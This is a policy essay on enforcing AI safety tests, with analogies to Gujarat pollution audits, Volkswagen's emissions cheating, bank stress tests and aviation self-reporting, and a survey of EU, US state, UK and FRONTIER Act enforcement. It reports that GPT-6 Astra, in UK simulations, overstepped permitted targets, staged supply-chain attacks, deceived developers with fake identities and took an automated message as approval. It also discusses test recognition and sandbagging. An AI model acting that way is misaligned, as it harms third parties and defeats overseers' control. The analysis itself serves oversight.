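The best evidence on lenient assessors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to hire a private auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The system had safeguards on paper. Auditors needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports.

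These safeguards didn't work well. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $500 at the time) for an audit, but a full audit cost 40,000 on average, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary from a research centre that helps run such experiments. So many auditors probably skipped some of the measurements.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system. They took 473 plants and randomly chose 233 for the new system, leaving the rest to hire their own auditors as before. For the 233 plants, the researchers made three changes:

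- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors 45,000 rupees per plant from a central fund.
- They had independent engineers repeat the measurements after a random 20% of visits.

In the second year they also paid accurate auditors more, from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate third to 52,500 for the most accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), while the independent measurements showed that 59% did. Across all pollutants, 29% of audit reports falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by 80%. J-PAL reports that auditors who worked under both systems at the same time were more truthful under the new one, so hiring better people does not fully explain the improvement.

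The plants' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, with the largest cuts at the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. In this case, more honest reporting made the existing consequences work better.

In a second experiment, Duflo and colleagues had government teams inspect some plants more than twice as often. The regulator issued more citations but did not impose significantly more costly penalties, such as closure. In preliminary results, pollution did not fall significantly. The researchers think the inspections had little effect because a penalty was still several steps away.

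The Gujarat study tested its main reforms as a package, so it can't show how much random assignment would have achieved without the higher pay or the repeat measurements. About 30% of plants in both groups submitted no audit in the first year, and many of them went unpunished, so honest auditors did not solve the problem of plants that avoid an audit altogether.

AI assessors also differ from the auditors in the study, who worked for small private firms. Duflo and colleagues expected less misreporting from large, mostly non-profit institutions with reputations to protect, and some AI evaluators, such as METR, are non-profits. But two competent AI evaluators may disagree about what to measure, whereas an engineer can remeasure a chimney within days using standard equipment.

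3ie, which funded the research, reports that Gujarat adopted random assignment and repeat checks in January 2015. It attributes the reform partly to local conditions, including a history of court supervision and broad agreement, even among auditors and industry, that the old system had failed. Frontier developers and their assessors haven't reached any such agreement.

### Volkswagen trained to the test

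Volkswagen cheated on a government test that cars had to pass before sale. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay $4.3 Billion*, engineers were designing a diesel engine in 2006 to meet stricter American limits on nitrogen oxides. They concluded that they couldn't meet the limits with a car that enough people would want to buy, so they wrote software to cheat.

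The official test put a car on rollers and ran it through a published sequence of speeds. The software turned the emission controls fully on when it detected that sequence. On the road it weakened them, and the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount. In 2014 the engineers improved the deception by making the software check the steering wheel's angle too.

Volkswagen sold about 590,000 of these cars in the United States. The Congressional Research Service cites a reported 11 million worldwide. The deception began to emerge in March 2014, when researchers at West Virginia University published on-road measurements. Volkswagen employees then misled regulators for more than 18 months with false technical explanations.

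Volkswagen agreed in January 2017 to pay $4.3 billion in criminal and civil penalties, on top of earlier American settlements worth $15.7 billion. The total was about $34,000 per car. Managers presumably had not expected to pay anything close to that, since the cheating had worked for years. The settlement also required Volkswagen to test its cars on the road with the type of portable equipment that had exposed the cheating.

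The case supports critics who say a binding test can lead a company to cheat, especially if honest compliance is expensive. It also shows how a company can exploit a test whose exact conditions it knows. An AI developer could similarly train its model to refuse the published questions about chemical weapons while leaving the underlying knowledge easy to reach. The developer wouldn't need separate cheating software, and outsiders might struggle to distinguish the training from an honest attempt to make the model safer.

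But one fraud doesn't show how often companies cheat, or that the emissions rules failed overall, because the rules may have led other manufacturers to make cleaner cars. Volkswagen's engineers cheated deliberately, whereas an AI model may learn to recognise tests, or to sandbag, without anyone at the company intending it. Penalties for fraud would do little to prevent that.

### Public tests and secret models for banks

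Bank regulators have tried both secret and public tests. The US Federal Reserve runs an annual stress test to see whether large banks could survive a severe recession. Banks submit data on their loans and trading, and the Fed uses its own models to estimate their losses. In 2025 it tested 22 banks against a scenario with 10% unemployment. It projected that they would lose more than $550 billion in total, but that every bank would still have more than the minimum required capital.

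A bank's stress test result helps determine how much capital it must hold, and so how much it can pay its shareholders. Some evidence suggests that banks prepare for the date of the test. Marcia Cornett and three co-authors reported in 2020 that tested banks raised their capital ratios more than other banks in the quarter when the test began, and that the gains later reversed. Regulators could partly prevent this by testing on unannounced dates. AI evaluators could likewise run unannounced retests of the version that customers are using.

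The Fed long kept important details of its models secret, partly to stop banks from arranging their business around them. An older stress test shows the risk of publishing such details. Congress required the regulator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to publish its test in enough detail for others to reproduce it. The regulator left the test largely unchanged through the housing boom, and both companies kept passing until shortly before the government took them over in September 2008. Their passing results don't prove that they gamed the test, because its assumptions about mortgage defaults were also out of date.

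Secrecy also draws objections from those being tested. Banking groups sued the Fed over its stress tests in December 2024, arguing that it was holding them to standards they couldn't see or comment on. In October 2025 the Fed proposed publishing its models and inviting comments on its scenarios. AI developers would have the same complaint if a secret test blocked a release.

Banks are easier to test than AI models in one respect, because they report their assets in standard forms and regulators have decades of data on past losses. AI evaluators have no comparable record of catastrophes. But the graduated consequences that the Fed has used since 2020 could work for AI. A somewhat worse result now generally means a somewhat higher capital requirement, whereas previously a bank could fail the test outright. Developers would gain less from manipulating a score by one point if one point never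 separated a full release from a ban.

### Two theoretical studies of AI rules

*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model to show how a safety rule can make a product less safe even if nobody cheats. In the model, one company develops a general-purpose AI system, and a second adapts it for a particular use, such as medicine. Both can spend money on safety. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the companies share the revenue.

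With an equal split and the simplest costs, their formulas give the product a safety level of 0.5 without regulation. The developer brings it to 0.25, and the adapter raises it from there to 0.5. If a regulator requires the adapter to reach 0.4, which is below the unregulated level, the developer can stop spending on safety because the adapter must bring the product up to 0.4 anyway. Safety then falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2, and the adapter's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04.

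If the regulator instead requires at least 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the adapter, safety doubles to 1 and each company's profit rises to 0.25. Both companies gain when both invest more, but without a rule neither can trust the other to do so. Laufer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions about costs, there is always some weak standard for the adapter alone that backfires, as long as the two companies share the revenue.

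The regulator in this study can see exactly how safe the product is, so the result does not apply to manipulated tests. The result also depends on customers paying for safety, which they may not do if most of the harm falls on other people. It does support placing duties on both the company that builds the model and those that deploy it.

Dave and colleagues studied testing directly, but in a simulated market with six AI developers, 51 groups of customers, several kinds of investor, a news outlet and a regulator. Over 40 rounds, each representing a month, developers invested partly to raise their benchmark scores. The researchers checked how well the scores matched what customers actually got.

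One study compared 13 public benchmarks with private versions. In ten runs where language models made the developers' strategic decisions, private tests narrowed the gap between scores and customer satisfaction on ten benchmarks and widened it on three. On one of those three, a test of clinical reasoning, the public version mostly rewarded medical knowledge. The private version gave more credit for general reasoning, where developers were already strong, so scores rose although customers were no more satisfied.

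The researchers built that difference into the simulation. When the private tests rewarded exactly the same skills as the public ones, the consistent pattern disappeared. An evaluator who replaces public questions with private ones should therefore check that both sets measure the same ability.

The simulation also tried an evaluator that charged developers for submissions and early access. In the two runs with language models, the gap between scores and satisfaction widened by only about 0.01 on average, and two runs are too few to support a conclusion. Dave and colleagues present the simulation as a source of hypotheses. The simulation leaves out companies' internal safety tests and release decisions, so it can't predict how developers would respond to a release gate.

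### Make hiding a result the worst option

A duty to test should stop developers from choosing not to look for problems. The law could require tests when training ends and before wide internal use, so that a developer can't avoid them by delaying release. It could also set minimum conditions, such as access to a version without safeguards and a set number of hours of expert work. Developers could register each safety test before running it and report every attempt, which would make it harder to try 20 versions and disclose only one. American law already requires companies to register most clinical trials of drugs, partly so that they can't leave failed trials unreported.

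The law also has to make concealment more expensive than disclosure. In the worked model, a developer that has just received a bad result loses $500 million if it discloses the result and accepts the delay. If it conceals the result, it expects to pay $20 million in damages plus any penalty. The expected penalty must therefore exceed $480 million. If a quarter of concealed results eventually come out, the penalty itself must exceed $1.92 billion.

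Whistleblowers could raise the chance that a hidden result is discovered, since it leaves records and several people usually know about it. Congress could add employee protections to the FRONTIER Act, whose July text lacks them. A smaller penalty would then be enough to deter developers from hiding results.

Severe penalties for concealing a test result can backfire if the penalty for skipping the test is small, because a worried developer would then choose not to test. The law therefore needs high penalties for both concealing results and skipping tests. It should not also fine the developer for a bad result, since the developer already bears the cost of the repair or delay.

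Legislators can also weaken the incentive by making the consequence cheaper. In the worked model, replacing the delay with a $20 million fix lowers the required expected fine from $53 million to $5 million. They can't do this for every danger, because officials may have to delay some models that have no quick fix. But a law that imposed a long delay for minor faults would give developers a reason to hide those too.

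### Who chooses and pays the assessor

The Gujarat experiment is a good reason to stop AI developers from choosing and paying their own assessors. Licensing, as the FRONTIER Act proposes for its independent verification organizations, would help exclude incompetent firms. But Gujarat's auditors were certified professionals, and they still reported what their clients wanted.

Developers could instead pay into a common fund, and a public body could assign a qualified assessor to each model at random. The assignment should last long enough for the assessor to learn how the developer works, but the developer should have no say in its renewal. A second team would repeat a random fifth of the assessments. If each assessment costs $5 million, the repeats add $1 million per model on average.

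Random assignment is difficult mainly because few organisations can test a frontier model well. Some specialise in cyberattacks or biology, and others may already have contracts with the developer, so a random draw could select an assessor that lacks the right skills or has a conflict of interest. To avoid this, the public body could draw separately for each kind of risk and exclude assessors with recent contracts. If only one suitable organisation remained, random assignment would achieve nothing, but central payment and repeat checks would still help.

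Paying assessors for accuracy would be harder than in Gujarat, because when two AI assessment teams disagree, the second might be the one that is wrong. The fund should not automatically cut an assessor's fee over a disagreement, since that would give assessors a reason to copy one another's conclusions. It could judge them on whether they followed their stated methods and reported the evidence fully.

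### Hidden questions and how they leak

Evaluators can keep the test questions secret while publishing the kinds of capability they test and the result that triggers action. Developers would know what the law expects, but couldn't train a model on the exact questions. After a bad result, evaluators could show the developer the questions that contributed to it, so that the developer can challenge mistakes, and then retire those questions.

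Keeping the questions hidden would take some effort, because if the developer runs the model on its own computers, its systems may record every question an evaluator sends. The evaluator could run the model on a secure government system, or the developer could agree to turn off logging and let an auditor confirm it. Using new questions for each round offers better protection, but good tests of dangerous biology are slow to write, and evaluators must make sure that each new set is about as hard as the old one.

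Keeping test questions secret wouldn't stop a model from recognising that it is being tested. Evaluators can reduce that risk by also examining records of real use, with privacy protections, much as the West Virginia researchers measured Volkswagen's cars on the road.

### Immunity for prompt reports

American aviation offers some protection to people who report their own mistakes. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots and other aviation workers and removed the reporters' names. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension by the FAA, although the agency can still find that the pilot broke the rules. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

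Under a separate FAA programme for companies, an airline can avoid a civil penalty if it reports an unintentional violation before the agency learns of it, stops the violation immediately and makes a lasting fix. This programme is closer to what an AI developer would need, for example after discovering that its agents had escaped from a test.

Air travel has become very safe, but aircraft, training and air traffic control have all improved, so it is hard to say how much protected reporting contributed. Pilots also have an unusually strong reason to report dangers, because they are on board.

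Immunity can weaken deterrence. Suppose, in the worked model, that a law unwisely adds a $100 million fine for every bad result, and that each bad result also requires a $20 million fix. The developer could cut the chance of a bad result from 10% to 5% by spending $4 million on extra care during training. The table compares the developer's cheapest choice with and without a rule that waives the fine if the developer reports the result promptly.

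| Expected fine for not testing (q × F) | No immunity | Immunity for prompt reports |
|---|---|---|
| Below $5 million | No test, no extra care | No test, no extra care |
| $5 million to $13 million | No test, no extra care | Tests and fixes, no extra care |
| Above $13 million | Tests, fixes and takes extra care | Tests and fixes, no extra care |

If officials seldom catch developers that don't test, immunity from fines for bad results helps, because those fines would only discourage testing. If officials catch them often, immunity removes developers' reason to take extra care in training. Immunity is therefore most useful while enforcement is weak, and legislators should review it as enforcement improves.

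The company programme in aviation has also failed in practice. In March 2007 Southwest Airlines disclosed that it had missed mandatory inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft. It then kept flying them for several days, and an FAA supervisor who was too close to the airline knew. A year later, after inspectors had taken their concerns to Congress, the FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million. The disclosure did little good because nobody made sure the airline grounded the aircraft.

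An AI law could give developers immunity only from the state's fine for an unintentional breach, so that victims could still sue. To qualify, a developer would have to report the breach within a short period, such as 72 hours, stop the dangerous activity and pass a retest. It would lose immunity if it repeated the breach, left out important facts or waited until someone else found out. Google would not have qualified after the Gemini break-ins, because it disclosed them only when a newspaper asked.

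## Whether an enforcer can act in time

A power to restrict a model achieves little if officials hear of the danger too late or have nobody who can judge it. To act on a bad test result, an enforcer needs:

1. knowledge that the model exists, ideally before release
2. access to the model and to the developer's test records
3. the power to demand documents the developer would rather keep
4. staff skilled enough to tell a serious result from a faulty one
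5. a procedure that reaches a decision before the developer has moved on to its next model
6. a penalty that a very rich company would notice

No current or proposed enforcer has all six.

| Enforcer | How it learns of a model | Access | Staff and money | Largest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European AI Office | Developers must notify it | Can demand documents and the model | 71 people in two enforcement units | 3% of worldwide turnover |
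| California | Public reports; private summaries of internal use | No right to test models | No testing body of its own | $1 million per violation |
| New York, from 2027 | Developers register; public reports | New centre will review safety frameworks | $55 million for the centre | $3 million per repeat violation |
| CAISI | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary | About $10 million a year | None |
| AISI | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary | £66 million a year; over 100 technical staff | None |
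| FRONTIER Act, July text | Public register and reports | Mostly through outside assessors | No money provided | $10 million per violation per day |

### Four months of European enforcement

The European Commission used its new powers within weeks of getting them on 2 August. Its first requests for information fell into two groups, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Most of the companies the AI Office contacted, more than 30, had to explain how they complied with copyright rules and supply missing summaries of their training data. In separate requests, the Commission asked developers about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models already on the market.

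The AI Office took longer to get to the agents that escaped in the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. On 6 November it sent further questions about how many incidents had happened, which models were involved and whether any had occurred in Europe. According to ECO, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said the companies had been reporting incidents as the law requires, but that the reports did not give an overall picture. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November.

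The Commission may open formal proceedings in December or wait until January, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. That would be five or six months after the Hugging Face breach. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra in the meantime.

Some of this delay was unavoidable. The Commission had no enforcement powers when the breach happened, and lawyers still dispute whether the AI Act covers incidents during testing (Constantin, 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). A few months is also a reasonable time to prepare a fine for a past breach, but it is far too long if the aim is to stop a dangerous model.

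Virkkunen has said that a company should not put a system it calls very dangerous on the market (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). OpenAI released Astra after rating its cyber capabilities at the company's own Critical level, and the Commission has announced no attempt to restrict it. OpenAI would answer that it added safeguards and limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. Checking whether those safeguards are adequate requires people who can attack them themselves.

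The AI Office has some of those people, though perhaps too few. It has more than 140 staff, of whom just over 40 work in its AI safety unit, most with technical backgrounds, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports 71 people in the safety and compliance units together, with about 40 more posts expected in 2027, which would bring the total to about 111. The policy group Pour Demain recommends at least 160 supervisory staff by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

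Recruitment has been slow at the top too. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported that the AI Office had attracted good researchers but still lacked a head of its safety unit and a lead scientific adviser. Mätzler reports that the Commission has since appointed the adviser.

### States that have only started

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026, but outsiders can't yet learn much about how well it works. Companies send their incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which does not have to publish its first anonymised summary until 2027. Ziosi and her co-authors, who reviewed the law a year after it passed, want California to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

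New York has opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, when the RAISE Act takes effect. A new office called DIGIT will oversee them. The Paypers reports that the state can act against companies that fail to register, but that a spokesperson would not explain how.

New York has also set up an evaluation centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital. It will test advanced systems and help DIGIT review developers' safety frameworks. This could give a state regulator technical advice from people developers don't pay. But the RAISE Act requires developers to publish and report information, not to hand over their models, so the centre will probably have to test what the public can use or ask developers for more access.

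### When an evaluator can only advise

Britain has the opposite problem from Brussels. Its testing team is strong but has no legal power. AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September, and published its findings on 28 September. Language models simulated the whole test environment, so nothing Astra did touched a real system (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

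AISI asked Astra only to complete a cybersecurity exercise. In 29.2% of runs, the model went beyond the permitted targets and completed a supply-chain attack, planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. GPT-5.6 Sol did this in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 never did, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created false identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. It often asked for permission before attacking, and an automated message left the decision to it. Astra sometimes treated this as approval, even when its written reasoning showed it suspected that no person had replied.

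AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks, and Astra may have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The result therefore shows that preventing these attacks depends heavily on the classifiers, but not that the public version would attack anyone. An authority with the power to delay a release could have required OpenAI to prove first that the classifiers reliably stop this behaviour, whereas AISI could only report the problem and let OpenAI decide what to do.

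OpenAI's system card, published on release day, disclosed that Astra had attempted simulated supply-chain attacks in independent tests, according to Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The launch announcement left those tests out and cited OpenAI's own result, in which Astra never strayed from its authorised target. A customer who read only the announcement would have been misled about how Astra behaved in testing.

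Much the same happened with GPT-6.2 Astra, which had been on the market for two weeks when AISI published its results on 1 December, though AISI had tested a pre-release version (TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*). AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the test, Zero Energy, as a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. AISI had spent five months building it and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, and its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

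AISI had again removed the public version's safeguards. The finding was still useful, because Britain's National Cyber Security Centre used it to warn that some business networks could be at risk and to urge organisations to take old systems offline. Evaluators with no power over developers can help defenders in this way. But the public warning came two weeks after the model's release, and Zero Energy took about twice as long to build as the roughly 11 weeks between the two Astra releases. If an enforcer waits for a problem to appear before designing a test, the next model will usually be out before the test is ready.

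### Three gaps in the FRONTIER Act

Critics who have read the FRONTIER Act's July text doubt that the Commerce Secretary could use its emergency power in time.

**Investigation.** A developer's incident report would have to give only the date, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use. The bill leaves further details to later regulations and gives officials no power to subpoena records or question staff about an incident. Yet the Secretary would need "adequate evidence" to defend an emergency order at a hearing. The Secretary could order an extra outside assessment for very large developers, which would partly fill the gap. For other developers, officials would mostly depend on what the developers chose to tell them.

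The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the US government created in 2022 to study major hacks, could not compel anyone to give evidence and rested on an executive order. It published a detailed account of the failures behind an intrusion into Microsoft's email service. In January 2025, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed its members while they were investigating the hacking of American telephone companies. By contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes, has subpoena power and a legal basis that only Congress can remove. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in September to create a permanent AI Safety Board within the Commerce Department, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026).

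**Money.** The July text appropriates no money for the new office. Congress often creates an agency in one law and funds it in another, so the money could still come, but a later Congress could leave the office with duties and no staff. Khan estimates that an earlier House draft implied about $100 million a year for CAISI, ten times its present budget. She thinks the main expenses would be secure computing facilities and experts whom the industry also wants to hire. Many would come from the companies they would then have to judge, so she wants rules on conflicts of interest and waiting periods between jobs.

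Under the bill's only compulsory warning system, independent verification organizations must refer an imminent catastrophic risk to the Secretary. Only the very large developers, about five companies, have to retain such an organization. Suppose a start-up has $100 million in revenue and has spent $2 billion on AI development. The emergency power would cover it, and it would need a yearly audit of whether it follows its own framework, but the auditor would have no duty to warn the Secretary about a dangerous model.

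Even after a referral, the Secretary could decide to do nothing. ARI wants a law that clearly directs an agency to penalise developers that fail to assess and address serious risks, so that enforcement doesn't depend on politics. A simple version would give the Secretary a fixed number of days to act on a referral or publish reasons for not acting. Congress could require the ordinary auditors to make referrals too. Representative Trahan's revised bill may change some of this.

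### If the evaluator misses its deadline

OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint for a federal law would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before public release, once it had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but not block a release. If CAISI lacked the staff or hardware to finish on time, the developer could release the model without penalty.

A good argument for automatic permission is that without it, an agency could block a release by staying silent and never have to give reasons that a court could examine. A deadline also gives officials a reason to start with the most important tests.

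Khan objects that this rule constrains developers least when the evaluator is most overloaded, because the model ships if the evaluator is too busy to act in time. She suggests allowing a time-limited extension or giving the evaluator enough money to keep pace with releases.

The choice of default decides who suffers when an evaluator has too little capacity, but it does not remove the shortage. Suppose five developers each finish a new frontier model every ten weeks, or 26 models a year in total, and the evaluator can properly test 12. Under automatic permission, 14 models a year go out untested. Under automatic delay, 14 models are still waiting at the end of the first year, which is more than a year's work for the evaluator, and the queue keeps growing.

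The better default when testing is unfinished depends on whether the developer can withdraw the model after release. For a model that stays on the developer's own computers, the law could allow one extension of perhaps 30 days, then let the release go ahead while testing continues. If the evaluator has already found something alarming, it should be able to block the release until testing is finished. For open weights, delay is the safer default, since a finding after release would change very little. If the agency delayed unreasonably, the developer could ask a court to order a decision, as American law already allows.

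Either way, the review period should start only when the developer has handed over everything on a published list. Otherwise a developer could improve its chance of automatic permission by supplying its test records slowly.

### What a fine costs a frontier developer

Reuters reported in August 2026 that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. That is about $178 million a day, or $124,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum penalties with revenue of that size.

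| Law or bill | Maximum penalty | Compared with $65 billion a year |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 8 minutes of revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | $3 million per repeat violation | 24 minutes of revenue |
| Schatz–Warner bill | $250,000 per violation per day | 0.14% of daily revenue |
| FRONTIER Act, for defying an emergency order | $10 million per violation per day | 5.6% of daily revenue |
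| AI Kill Switch Act, for defying an emergency order | $20 million a day | 11% of daily revenue |
| EU AI Act | 3% of annual turnover | 11 days of revenue |

If revenue has grown since July, the American fines are an even smaller share of it. The maximum European fine rises with a company's revenue, but with a lag, because the Commission calculates it from the previous financial year. If revenue has tripled since then, the maximum is only 1% of current annual revenue, or less than four days' worth.

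Paying even a daily fine may cost a company less than complying with an order. If the suspended model brought in half of this company's revenue, complying would cost it about $89 million a day, compared with $10 million a day for defying the order. Prosecutors could charge several violations at once, but the FRONTIER Act's maximum sentence of ten years in prison for wilful violations would probably deter executives more than the fine.

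Even California's small fine can have an effect, since a public finding that a company broke its own safety framework could worry customers and help people suing it. Legislators who want the penalty itself to matter should tie it to turnover, as the EU does, or to what the company gained by breaking the rule.

### Whistleblowers and the chance of detection

A $10 million fine with a 1-in-20 chance of detection has the same expected cost, $500,000, as a $1 million fine with a 1-in-2 chance. Unlike a higher fine, better detection can also let officials find a skipped test before release, when they can still have the developer run it.

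If five employees know that their company skipped a test, and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 41%. If legal protection raises each person's chance to 25%, the chance of at least one report rises to 76%.

In the earlier model of a developer facing a delay costing $500 million, the developer would test only if the expected fine for not testing exceeded $53 million. If every report led to a fine, the fine would have to be about $130 million without whistleblower protection and $70 million with it. The protection would nearly halve the fine needed, but both figures are far above anything an American state can impose.

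The FRONTIER Act would set up a confidential channel that accepts reports from anyone, but it would not stop a company from firing an employee who used it. The longer House draft that preceded it included protections against retaliation. Khan considers these among the easiest provisions to write, because Congress can copy existing laws on financial fraud and California's rules in SB 53. The law would have to say which disclosures it covers, who may receive them and where an employee who suffers retaliation can bring a case. It would also have to define the danger, because if it protects only reports of "severe risk" and leaves the term vague, employees can't know in advance whether it covers their reports.

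Protection from dismissal may not be enough to persuade employees to report problems when their shares in the company are worth millions. American securities law also pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected when penalties exceed $1 million. A similar share of California's maximum fine would be at most $300,000, so such rewards would work only alongside much larger penalties.

Mätzler reports that the AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool and a channel for businesses that build on other companies' models. Those businesses also have a legal right to complain about a developer, which could help when a model starts causing problems in their products. But most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, where an EU law may do little to protect their jobs if they report a problem.
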